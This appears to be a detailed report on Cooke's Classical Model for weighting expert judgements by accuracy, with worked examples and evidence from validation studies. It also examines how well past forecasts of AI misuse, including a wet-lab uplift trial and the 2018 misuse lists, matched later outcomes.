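Taking the mean or median of a Delphi panel's answers weights every member equally, however accurate they have been before. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their accuracy. In his procedure, the Classical Model, experts answer two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the organiser wants answered. Seed questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the true answers or soon will. The analyst scores each expert on the seed questions and uses the scores to weight the experts' answers to the target questions.

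Analysts have used the method for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and melting ice sheets. The main argument for it is that many experts misjudge how much they know. Colson and Cooke (2018) reported in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate, meaning well calibrated.

### From answers to weights

For each quantity, an expert states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Suppose an expert is asked how many complaints of voice-cloning fraud a police force will receive next month and answers 20, 60 and 200. The expert then sees a 5% chance of fewer than 20 complaints, 45% of 20 to 60, 45% of 60 to 200, and 5% of more than 200. These four ranges, or bins, have the same probabilities for every question, so the analyst can count how many true answers fall into each bin and compare the shares with 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

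The formulas below follow Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. Let s₁ to s₄ be the observed shares for N seed questions and p₁ to p₄ the stated probabilities. The relative information measures the gap between them:

I(s | p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

It is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and an empty bin adds nothing. The analyst multiplies it by 2N and looks up the result in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the calibration score, which is a p-value. It is the probability that an expert whose quantiles were right would do at least this badly by chance. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the true answers fit the expert's probabilities better.

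An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the analyst also calculates an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval containing every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is the sum of the four terms pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over all questions, where rₖ is the share of this interval that the expert's k-th bin takes up. Narrower ranges score higher, and halving the width of every range typically adds about 0.6. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst can do the same on a logarithmic scale.

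An expert's weight is the product of the two scores:

weight = calibration × information, if calibration is at least α; otherwise 0

The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1. To find the cut-off α, the analyst treats the combined answer as one more expert, scores it on the seed questions, and chooses the α that gives it the highest product.

The combined answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, not their quantiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts with 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives a range of about 0 to 11. SaferAI in effect averaged distributions with equal weights when it picked one of its nine experts at random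 for each simulation run. With performance weights, it would have picked the more accurate experts more often.

### An example with ten seeds

Suppose Ana and Ben each give ranges for ten seed questions. Ana's ranges miss two of the true answers, one that lies below her range and one that lies above it, while Ben's miss six.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
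| 2N × I(s \| p) | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.004 |
| Weight, without a cut-off | 99.5% | 0.5% |

For Ana, the two outer bins contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) each and the two inner bins 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) each. The total is 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. No other result with ten seeds gives a higher calibration score, because an exact match would need half an answer in each outer bin.

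Ben's information score corresponds to ranges roughly a quarter as wide as Ana's. This raises Ben's product by a factor of 2.5, but Ben's calibration score is more than 400 times lower. Any cut-off above 0.002 would remove Ben. Cooke intended calibration to dominate in this way, so that information mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

The calibration score falls steeply as misses accumulate. An expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 would score 0.10, between Ana's score and Ben's but much closer to Ben's. The score also falls when an expert's medians are mostly too low or mostly too high. If nine of the ten true answers lie within an expert's ranges but all ten are above the medians (0, 0, 9, 1), the score is 0.003.

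A variant called item weights uses a separate information score for each question, so a fraud investigator who gives a very wide range on a biology question loses weight only on that question. This works if experts recognise what they don't know, and Cooke cites anecdotal evidence that they get better at this with training.

The method can also handle events that either happen or don't, which suits many misuse scenarios. Experts assign each event to a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 20%, and the analyst checks how often the events in each range occur. Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that analysts can use the same mathematics in the last step of the IDEA protocol, which does not prescribe how to combine the final estimates. A developer could therefore hold the discussion first and weight the private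 answers afterwards, if it can find suitable seed questions about AI misuse.

### Testing the weights on other questions

Organisers usually consult experts because the true answers to the target questions will not be available soon, so researchers test the weights on the seed questions instead. They calculate the weights from some of these questions and test them on the rest against equal weighting, in which every expert's distribution counts the same.

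*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) cross-validates the weighting in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tried every possible split of that size, so a study with ten seeds had 45 splits. They scored each combination of the experts' judgments by the product of calibration and information, then averaged the results. Cooke and two other colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, including the original 33.

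| | Colson and Cooke | Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 33 | 49 |
| Experts | 320 | 530 |
| Seed questions | 369 | 580 |
| Studies in which performance weights scored higher | 26 | 42 |
| Chance of so many if the methods were equally good | 0.1% | 0.00002% |

Unless the earlier results changed, performance weights scored higher in all 16 of the added studies.

However, the weighted combinations scored higher because their ranges were narrower, even though they were somewhat less accurate. In the 49 studies, their calibration score on the test questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights; perfect calibration would average 0.5. In the 33 studies, their information score was about twice as high, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Cooke and colleagues consider the narrower ranges worth the lost accuracy, and for many engineering questions they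 probably are. They may not be for a tail scenario. If a developer would suffer more from overlooking a huge loss than from preparing for one that never comes, it has reason to keep the wider range.

The benefit also varied a lot between panels. On a panel of 12 experts on bioterrorism agents, the performance-weighted combination scored about twice as high as the equal-weighted one. On a panel about surgical procedures, it scored less than half as high. The benefit depended most on whether the panel had at least one well-calibrated expert. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, performance weights raised the combined score by 54% on average, compared with 14% when it was below. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seeds explained the differences between panels.

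An organiser who only wants a best estimate gains less from weighting. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways to produce one. Averaging the experts' medians gave an error 1.46 times that of the median of the equal-weighted distribution, and 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted distribution. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them into one distribution, which requires no seed questions. The error from equal weighting was only about 13% larger than the error from performance weighting, and the comparison favoured performance weighting because the analysts had fitted the weights to the same questions.

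Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts' differences in accuracy were just luck. For each question, they randomly reassigned a panel's answers among its members, so that each scrambled expert had a mix of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times per panel. If the differences were luck, the real panels would look like the scrambled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled panels, whereas luck would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck alone might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

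Cooke and colleagues conclude that equal weighting can't be as good as performance weighting, since it ignores these differences. This goes further than the test supports, because experts may really differ while ten questions measure the difference too crudely for the weights to be useful. The test on other questions is a better guide to whether weighting helps, even if it has less statistical power.

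### A dispute about leaving questions out

An earlier test was less favourable. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that the analyst had not used to set the weights. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce at least that many about a fifth of the time.

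In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) used half of each study's seeds to predict the other half, then swapped the halves. In 13 studies with enough seeds, performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. Cooke also suggested that Clemen's test was biased against the method, and Colson and Cooke explain the bias with a coin example. Suppose a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert had put the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. They did equally well, so they get equal weights, and the combined chance of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert's forecasts fit the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's, so the first expert gets four times the weight. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then uses it to predict the removed tail. Removing one of the heads likewise lowers the combined chance of heads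 to 32%, so the combination looks bad on every toss.

The example uses a simpler kind of weight than the Classical Model does, but in both, removing a question that an expert answered badly raises the weight given to that expert's prediction of it. Colson and Cooke also mention two tests of this kind by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, who found a significant advantage for performance weights in the test covering 28 studies and no significant difference in the one covering 40. In a third approach, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every split of the seeds in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Overall, the evidence suggests that performance weights have a real but uneven advantage.

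Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and collaborators. A small comparison by other researchers gave less clear results. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) asked three specialists ten seed questions about motor neurone disease. They compared performance weights, equal weights and SHELF, a procedure in which experts discuss their answers and agree on one distribution.

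| Measure | Performance weights | Equal weights | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 14.7 | 26.6 | 18.8 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 36.3 | 37.3 | 34.9 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Performance weights gave the best single estimates, but on the two measures that cover the whole distribution they did about as well as equal weights, and the discussion did better than both. These results come from one panel of three people, so they aren't conclusive. The experts had also answered the questions once before discussing them, and Williams and colleagues removed one seed at a time, as Clemen had.

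### Few seeds, and weights that pile up

Bolger and Rowe (2014), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, raised the more basic objection that a handful of seed questions can't show which experts are better. According to Williams and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe calculated that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Panels typically answer about ten seed questions. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance.

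Both sides are partly right. The objection applies to small differences in calibration score, but the data contain very large ones. The scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts are scored independently, one will get at least twice the other's score about half the time, and at least ten times about one time in ten. A developer should not treat a gap of that size as evidence that one expert is better. But in the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was on average 890,000 times the worst expert's (geometric mean). Ten seed questions are enough to identify someone whose ranges miss most of the true answers, but not enough to rank the good experts.

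The choice of seed questions can also determine how much weight each expert gets. In the motor neurone study, the method gave one specialist no weight and the other two 52% and 48%. The excluded specialist's answers had differed most from the others' on four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those four questions, the same specialist would have received the largest weight, 45%. The specialist may have had trouble with the unit rather than lacked medical knowledge.

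Language models can answer far more seed questions than busy experts will. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but less robust when the group included unreliable ones, which the seed questions could identify. Cooke's weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not the best on every measure. The method did not need a large seed set, although more seeds made the weights for individual subjects more stable. These results give some support for using the method on simulated panels.

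Even with human experts who differ greatly, the method often puts nearly all the weight on one or two of them. With item weights, a single expert received all the weight in 12 of the 33 studies. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights after leaving out each of the 560 possible sets of three seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which seeds were left out.

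Cooke replies that giving an expert no weight is not a rejection, because the other experts already cover what that expert would add and the analyst can still use the expert's answers to check how robust the result is. The data also give some support for concentrating the weight. In the 49 studies, performance weights doubled the combined score on average when one expert received all the weight, and raised it by 40% otherwise. A panel with one outstanding expert probably does well to follow that person.

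Another option is to drop the cut-off. Willy Aspinall, who has run many studies with the Classical Model, sets it low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke considers this not quite consistent with the theory but admits that it has worked well. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) compared the two versions on panels of eight simulated experts. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the error on new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. With an optimised cut-off, they reduced it by 6% at most and in one case slightly increased it. These results depend on how realistically the experts were simulated, but dropping the cut-off takes no extra work and keeps more opinions in the result.

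Weighting by measured accuracy matters when one expert holds an unusual view, such as the specialist in bank runs who put the chance of a banking crisis at 30% when eight colleagues put it at 1%. Equal weights give 4.2%. If the specialist got half the total weight based on answers to the seed questions, the result would be 15.5%, and if the specialist got none, it would be 1%. The majority doesn't pressure the specialist, as it can in a Delphi study. But the result could depend on two or three seed questions that have little to do with bank runs, so a developer should report the equal-weighted figure beside the weighted one.

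### Incentives to answer honestly

Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to give their honest opinion on every question. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. The usual proper rules score each answer separately and add up the results, but the calibration score depends on how a whole set of answers is distributed over the bins.

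Cooke's defence is that the weights are proper in the long run, meaning that with enough questions, experts maximise their expected score only by stating quantiles that match their beliefs. The cut-off exists because the proof requires one. With ten questions, the guarantee is weaker. An expert could give enormous ranges on eight questions and deliberately absurd ones on the other two, one far too low and one far too high. Exactly one true answer would then fall in each outer bin, as in Ana's result, which an honest and perfectly calibrated expert achieves only about one time in ten. The enormous ranges would reduce the information score, but that score counts for much less. Few experts would do this, though some might if they wanted their view of a contested risk to prevail.

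Cooke also argued that adding up proper scores can reward the wrong person. Two forecasters might each give the chance of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. When the first forecaster says 5%, it rains on 5 of the 100 days; at 15%, it rains on 15, and so on. With the second, it never rains after a forecast of 45% or less and always rains after one of 55% or more. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, but the second gets the better quadratic score, 0.835 against 0.665.

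This shows that the two kinds of score measure different things, but it doesn't show that calibration is more useful. Anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster, who is always on the right side of 50%. A developer choosing between scenarios may care most about telling those that will happen from those that won't. An expert who gives every scenario the same average probability can be well calibrated but doesn't help with that choice. Calibrated ranges are more useful for estimating a quantity, such as the size of a loss. A developer that asks both kinds of question could report a proper score alongside Cooke's.

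### Seeds that share a cause

The calibration formula treats the seed questions as independent, and Calleo examined what happens when they aren't. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If attacks rose unexpectedly worldwide that year, an expert's answers would be too low for most regions. The formula would count these as separate errors, although they all came from failing to foresee the same thing.

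Calleo estimated how many independent questions each set of seeds was worth.

| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Equivalent independent seeds | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 15 | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 8 | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 6 | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

The last column is wide because the data can't fully separate a surprise that affected all the seeds from a bias that all the experts shared. Either one would put the true answers on the same side of everyone's estimates.

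The simplest correction is to replace N in the formula with the number of equivalent seeds. If Ana and Ben's ten seeds were equivalent to only six, Ben's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.03 and Ana's from 0.83 to 0.91. Ana's weight would fall from 99.5% to about 93%. Ana would still be clearly better, but the evidence against Ben would be weaker.

In simulations with 20 seeds and fairly strong dependence between them, the ordinary score fell below 0.05 for 18% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. Asking more questions of the same kind does not solve this. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25 in Calleo's model, a thousand seeds are equivalent to fewer than 15 independent ones. Questions about AI fraud in ten countries could have this problem, since one new AI model might raise the figures in all of them. A developer would learn more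 from varied questions. At the least, the developer could record the region, period and type of each seed so that an analyst can estimate the overlap.

The correction changed the weights more than the overall verdicts on the experts. In the terrorism and conflict study, one expert's calibration score rose from 0.015 to 0.079 and their weight from 14% to 22%, but under some other assumptions the score stayed below 0.05. In the political violence study, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 before the correction, and almost all still did afterwards. In the simulations, corrected weights predicted new answers no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes slightly worse. Calleo attributes this to the ordinary score being too harsh on everyone but still penalising the worst experts most. The correction is therefore more useful for judging a panel's quality than for improving its forecasts.

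The political violence panel shows why organisers estimating deliberate harm need to see experts' calibration scores as well as their weights. The ordinary method gave one expert 98% of the weight, even though that expert's calibration score was also below 0.001. Weights are relative, so an expert can receive a high weight just by scoring better than the rest of a poor panel.

### What the weights leave out

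The Classical Model applies only to questions that somebody has already written. It measures how well people estimate quantities and judge probabilities, which requires seed questions with true answers. "What misuse have we overlooked?" has no such answer. Someone could give poor quantiles on all ten seeds and still be the only panelist to think of a new kind of fraud. A developer that used the weights to choose whom to ask for scenarios would lose that person's ideas, and the method would not reveal the loss.

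## Can judgements about AI misuse be checked against what happened?

An organiser who wants to weight experts by their accuracy needs questions about AI misuse with known answers. Such questions are scarce, because nobody keeps a full count of misuse and the most feared scenarios have not happened. In the most direct test so far, people predicted the result of a randomised trial.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

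The trial tested one part of a much-discussed scenario in which an untrained person uses a language model to produce a dangerous virus. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks, which stand in for the work of producing a virus.

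Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions:

| | Success with internet only | Success with models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
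| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices in both groups would do, and overestimated those with models far more. Hong and colleagues had made the same mistake when deciding how many people to recruit, assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the result, and those of the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. This may be because specialists find it hard to remember how difficult such tasks are for a beginner. But the evidence for this ranking is weak, because none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly redrew their samples at random, the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws, which leaves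 a fair chance that other forecasters would have produced a different order. All the groups also predicted the same trial, so a group could look skilled because its general outlook happened to suit that trial.

The trial was also too small to settle how much models help. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 (27/12) implied by the full panel's medians. The trial contradicts the prediction that about a quarter of novices with models would succeed, but it doesn't rule out models doubling a small chance of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' medians imply a factor of 1.3 and the superforecasters'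 a factor of 2. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what people believed, but the virologists may have been wrong mainly about how hard the work is for anyone, rather than about how much models help.

The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

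Such a small change is defensible because the trial tested novices, whereas the outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or a trained attacker. The forecasters had not expected a result in the other direction to matter greatly either. When asked to suppose that a later trial found a success rate of 25% with models and 5% without, they raised their median only to 0.7%. Their estimates also moved closer together in the second survey, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result. Some of that agreement may be the convergence that occurs in Delphi panels even when nobody has learned anything.

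A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. Many people had expected novices to fail for lack of hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one of the core tasks using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original records suggested that 56 participants with models chose suitable materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. They attribute part of the low success rate to wrong advice from the models on steps that needed only a computer, and report that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes. After the trial but before this analysis, the forecasters predicted that participants with models would have a success rate of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Those predictions may be too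 low.

### Capabilities that arrived early

In an earlier study, experts had made the opposite mistake. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters predicted when models would reach certain capabilities. One capability was matching the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study. The institute then had existing models take the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

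This affected the experts' risk estimates too. Their median estimate for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the virologists. By their own estimates, the risk was already five times the baseline when the study appeared. Yet the panel for the laboratory trial, questioned months after o3's result, again started from 0.3% for a similar event. The panels had different members and used different definitions, so the experts did not necessarily contradict themselves. But experts' predictions of how a new capability would change their risk estimates may be a poor guide to the estimates experts give once it exists.

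People have thus underestimated how well models would do on a test and overestimated how well beginners using models would do at a laboratory bench. A larger set of forecasts shows a similar split. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the predictions.

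Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the domain experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The most surprising outcome was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

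The superforecasters were therefore closer than the specialists on carbon removal and the laboratory trial, but further off on AI progress, possibly because they generally expect less change, which helps on questions where little changes. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A developer that picks its panel by past accuracy should check which kinds of questions the candidates forecast accurately.

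### Two old lists of misuse

One can check predictions about which misuses people will attempt by comparing an old list of scenarios with the misuse that later came to light. Trials and test scores do not show what people will attempt.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed 19 kinds of attack on digital, physical and political security. It covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. The work began with a workshop in Oxford for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

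University College London held a similar exercise in February 2019, looking up to 15 years ahead. It brought together 14 academics, 10 people from public bodies such as the police, and 7 from business. Working in small groups, they compared possible crimes on four criteria: harm, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. For each criterion, a group placed the crimes on a grid shaped like a bell curve, with room for only one crime at either extreme. As Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020) explain in *AI-enabled future crime*, the organisers averaged and standardised these positions and then calculated a score for each of 18 categories of crime:

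score = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how serious it would be. The score is the smaller of the two, so a crime needs both sums to be high to rank high. For example, a crime with sums of 2.0 and −0.5 scores −0.5 and ranks below one with sums of 0.3 and 0.4, which scores 0.3. The crimes are ranked by concern, and the ranking contains no probabilities.

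Fake audio and video impersonating a person ranked first. The rest of the top group was driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to their victims, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news. Forged art and music ranked last.

Developers now publish accounts of the misuse they find. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations it stopped in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026. These operations included spying on more than 20 organisations by a group aligned with Russia, CyberScoop reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds cases of state surveillance, weapons software and biological research. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), from CETaS, a British research centre on technology and security,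 found that criminal use of AI was accelerating in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse images. The table compares Anthropic's seven areas and the abuse images with the older lists.

| Misuse found in 2025 and 2026 | On the 2018 list? | On the London list? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Influence operations | Yes | Yes, as fake news |
| Scams and fraud | Yes | Yes, impersonation ranked first |
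| Surveillance | Yes, by states | Partly, as stalking |
| Help with conventional weapons | Partly, as attacks with drones and robots | Partly, as drones and military robots |
| Copying a developer's model | Yes | No |
| Biological misuse | No | No |
| Sexual abuse images of children | No | No |

The clearest successful prediction concerns impersonation. Brundage and colleagues suggested that attackers might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. In January 2024, criminals defrauded a company in Hong Kong by using deepfakes to impersonate its senior executives. *Deepfake-induced harm and AI accountability* cites this case as a practical example of the problem. Brundage and colleagues also foresaw chatbots that win a victim's trust over a long conversation. Anthropic (2025) described a bot that helped run romance scams, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026)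 opens its case studies with romance scams.

The omissions have more than one likely cause. The Oxford workshop drew on experts in drones and cybersecurity, which both feature heavily in its list, but biology was not among the fields it named. Language models could also do far less biology in 2018. But both groups already knew about the technology for fake images. In London, the participants mostly rated crimes that the organisers had prepared under four themes, although they could add their own. They also tended to give low ratings to crimes against single victims, including stalking, which they thought could not be done at scale. They might have rated abuse images low too if somebody had proposed them. But AI can produce such images in bulk, and *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a British workshop on real cases, mentions some cases with thousands of criminal images.

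Several of the more cinematic scenarios do not seem to have happened. Brundage and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. The London workshop put driverless vehicles used as weapons in its top group and small burgling robots near the bottom. None of these appears in the developers' accounts, although the 15-year period the London workshop considered runs until 2034.

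Most of the misuse that developers describe is more ordinary. OpenAI found fake job schemes and comment spam in 2025, and later that year reported that the people it had caught were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. This fits the 2018 report's broader expectation that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and available to more people. According to CyberScoop's summary, Anthropic's 2026 report describes AI as having removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals.

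The accounts are incomplete, though. A developer sees only what people do with its own models, misses abuse that it isn't looking for, and chooses which cases to publish. An attack with a driverless car, for example, would not show up in its data. The cases are also often attempts that the developer stopped, so the table's entry for biological misuse means that people tried something, not that anyone was harmed.

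### Why vague scenarios look accurate

A strict judge could change several of the table's answers. Brundage and colleagues described attackers who work out a model's parameters by studying its outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of copying Claude by training their own models on its outputs, which has a similar purpose but is a different method. Whether this counts as a hit depends on how closely an event has to match its description.

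Timing is another difficulty. The five years covered by the 2018 report ended in February 2023, eleven months before the Hong Kong fraud. The report never said that the impersonation scenario would happen by a given date, though a judge might still call it late. It described its examples as "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and said that some might never be realised. Because the list was meant to show a range of possibilities, it is unfair to mark the report down for the robot bomb or to credit it with an accurate forecast of fraud.

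Broad headings make hits easy to find. If a determined reader has a 90% chance of finding a matching event for each of the 19 headings, about 17 will count as hits, whoever wrote the list. A better test would compare the experts' list with a simple baseline, such as a list of common serious crimes with "using AI" added to each. That baseline would have included fraud, espionage and sexual abuse images. Judging by the table, it might have done about as well as either group of experts.

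A forecast can still be hard to check even if it includes a date and a number. In a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within the next 12 months. Brundage and colleagues, who cite the survey, knew of no publicly documented attack of this kind, but they pointed out that outsiders often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, simple automation or human labour. Nobody could have said with confidence after the 12 months whether the 62% were right.

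### Choosing seed questions

A seed question about misuse has to name an observable event, a date, and the source that will settle the answer. The experts must not be able to look up the answer or influence it. Incident counts, trial results and dated capability milestones can all meet these conditions, but each has different weaknesses.

Incident counts are the most direct measure of misuse. Anthropic's analysis of cyberattacks covered 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. An organiser could ask people to predict how many accounts the next analysis will cover. But that number depends on more than how many attackers there are. It also depends on how many people use Claude, how well Anthropic detects abuse and which accounts it chooses to study, so an expert on criminals could get it badly wrong because the detection software changed. Counts from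 police forces and banks also have gaps, because many victims never report fraud, but using several sources makes it less likely that one organisation's practices determine who scores well.

Trial results are better evidence about uplift, because random assignment separates the effect of the model from differences between its users. But trials are slow and expensive. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The same author considers predictions recorded in advance very useful for interpreting a trial, and proposes running trials about twice a year. A single trial can supply many seed questions. Parry and colleagues used 12 with known outcomes to identify their most accurate forecasters. However, the outcomes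 of questions about one trial share causes, so 12 such questions are weaker evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than 12 independent ones.

Capability milestones are quick and easy to check, as the test of o3 showed, but they are further removed from harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models did better than experts on several sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours to work on them. In the laboratory trial, models gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks. An expert's prediction that models would help novices with biology would therefore be correct according to the first study but, at best, unproven according to the trial.

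*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, and reporting results by type of user. A seed question should be equally precise about who uses which models, for what task, for how long, and compared with whom. "Will AI make refund fraud worse?" could become "What percentage of the refund claims this retailer receives between January and March will its fraud team classify as using AI-generated photos?"

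The mix of seed questions also affects which experts the method favours. If the questions are all about test scores, it will favour people who expect fast change, and if they are all about physical work or rare events, it will favour people who expect very little change. A developer should include both kinds and check whether the same experts do well on each before combining the results.

### Close to the tail, but not in it

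No choice of seed questions solves the problem of tail scenarios. Suppose an expert gives a certain misuse a probability below 0.1% per year, and the year passes without it. It would probably not have occurred even if the true figure were 1% or 10%.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how many cases without an event are needed to rule out a given probability. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a probability of p or more with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this minimum is about 3/p.

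| To confirm that a probability is below | Cases needed, all without the event |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 |
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

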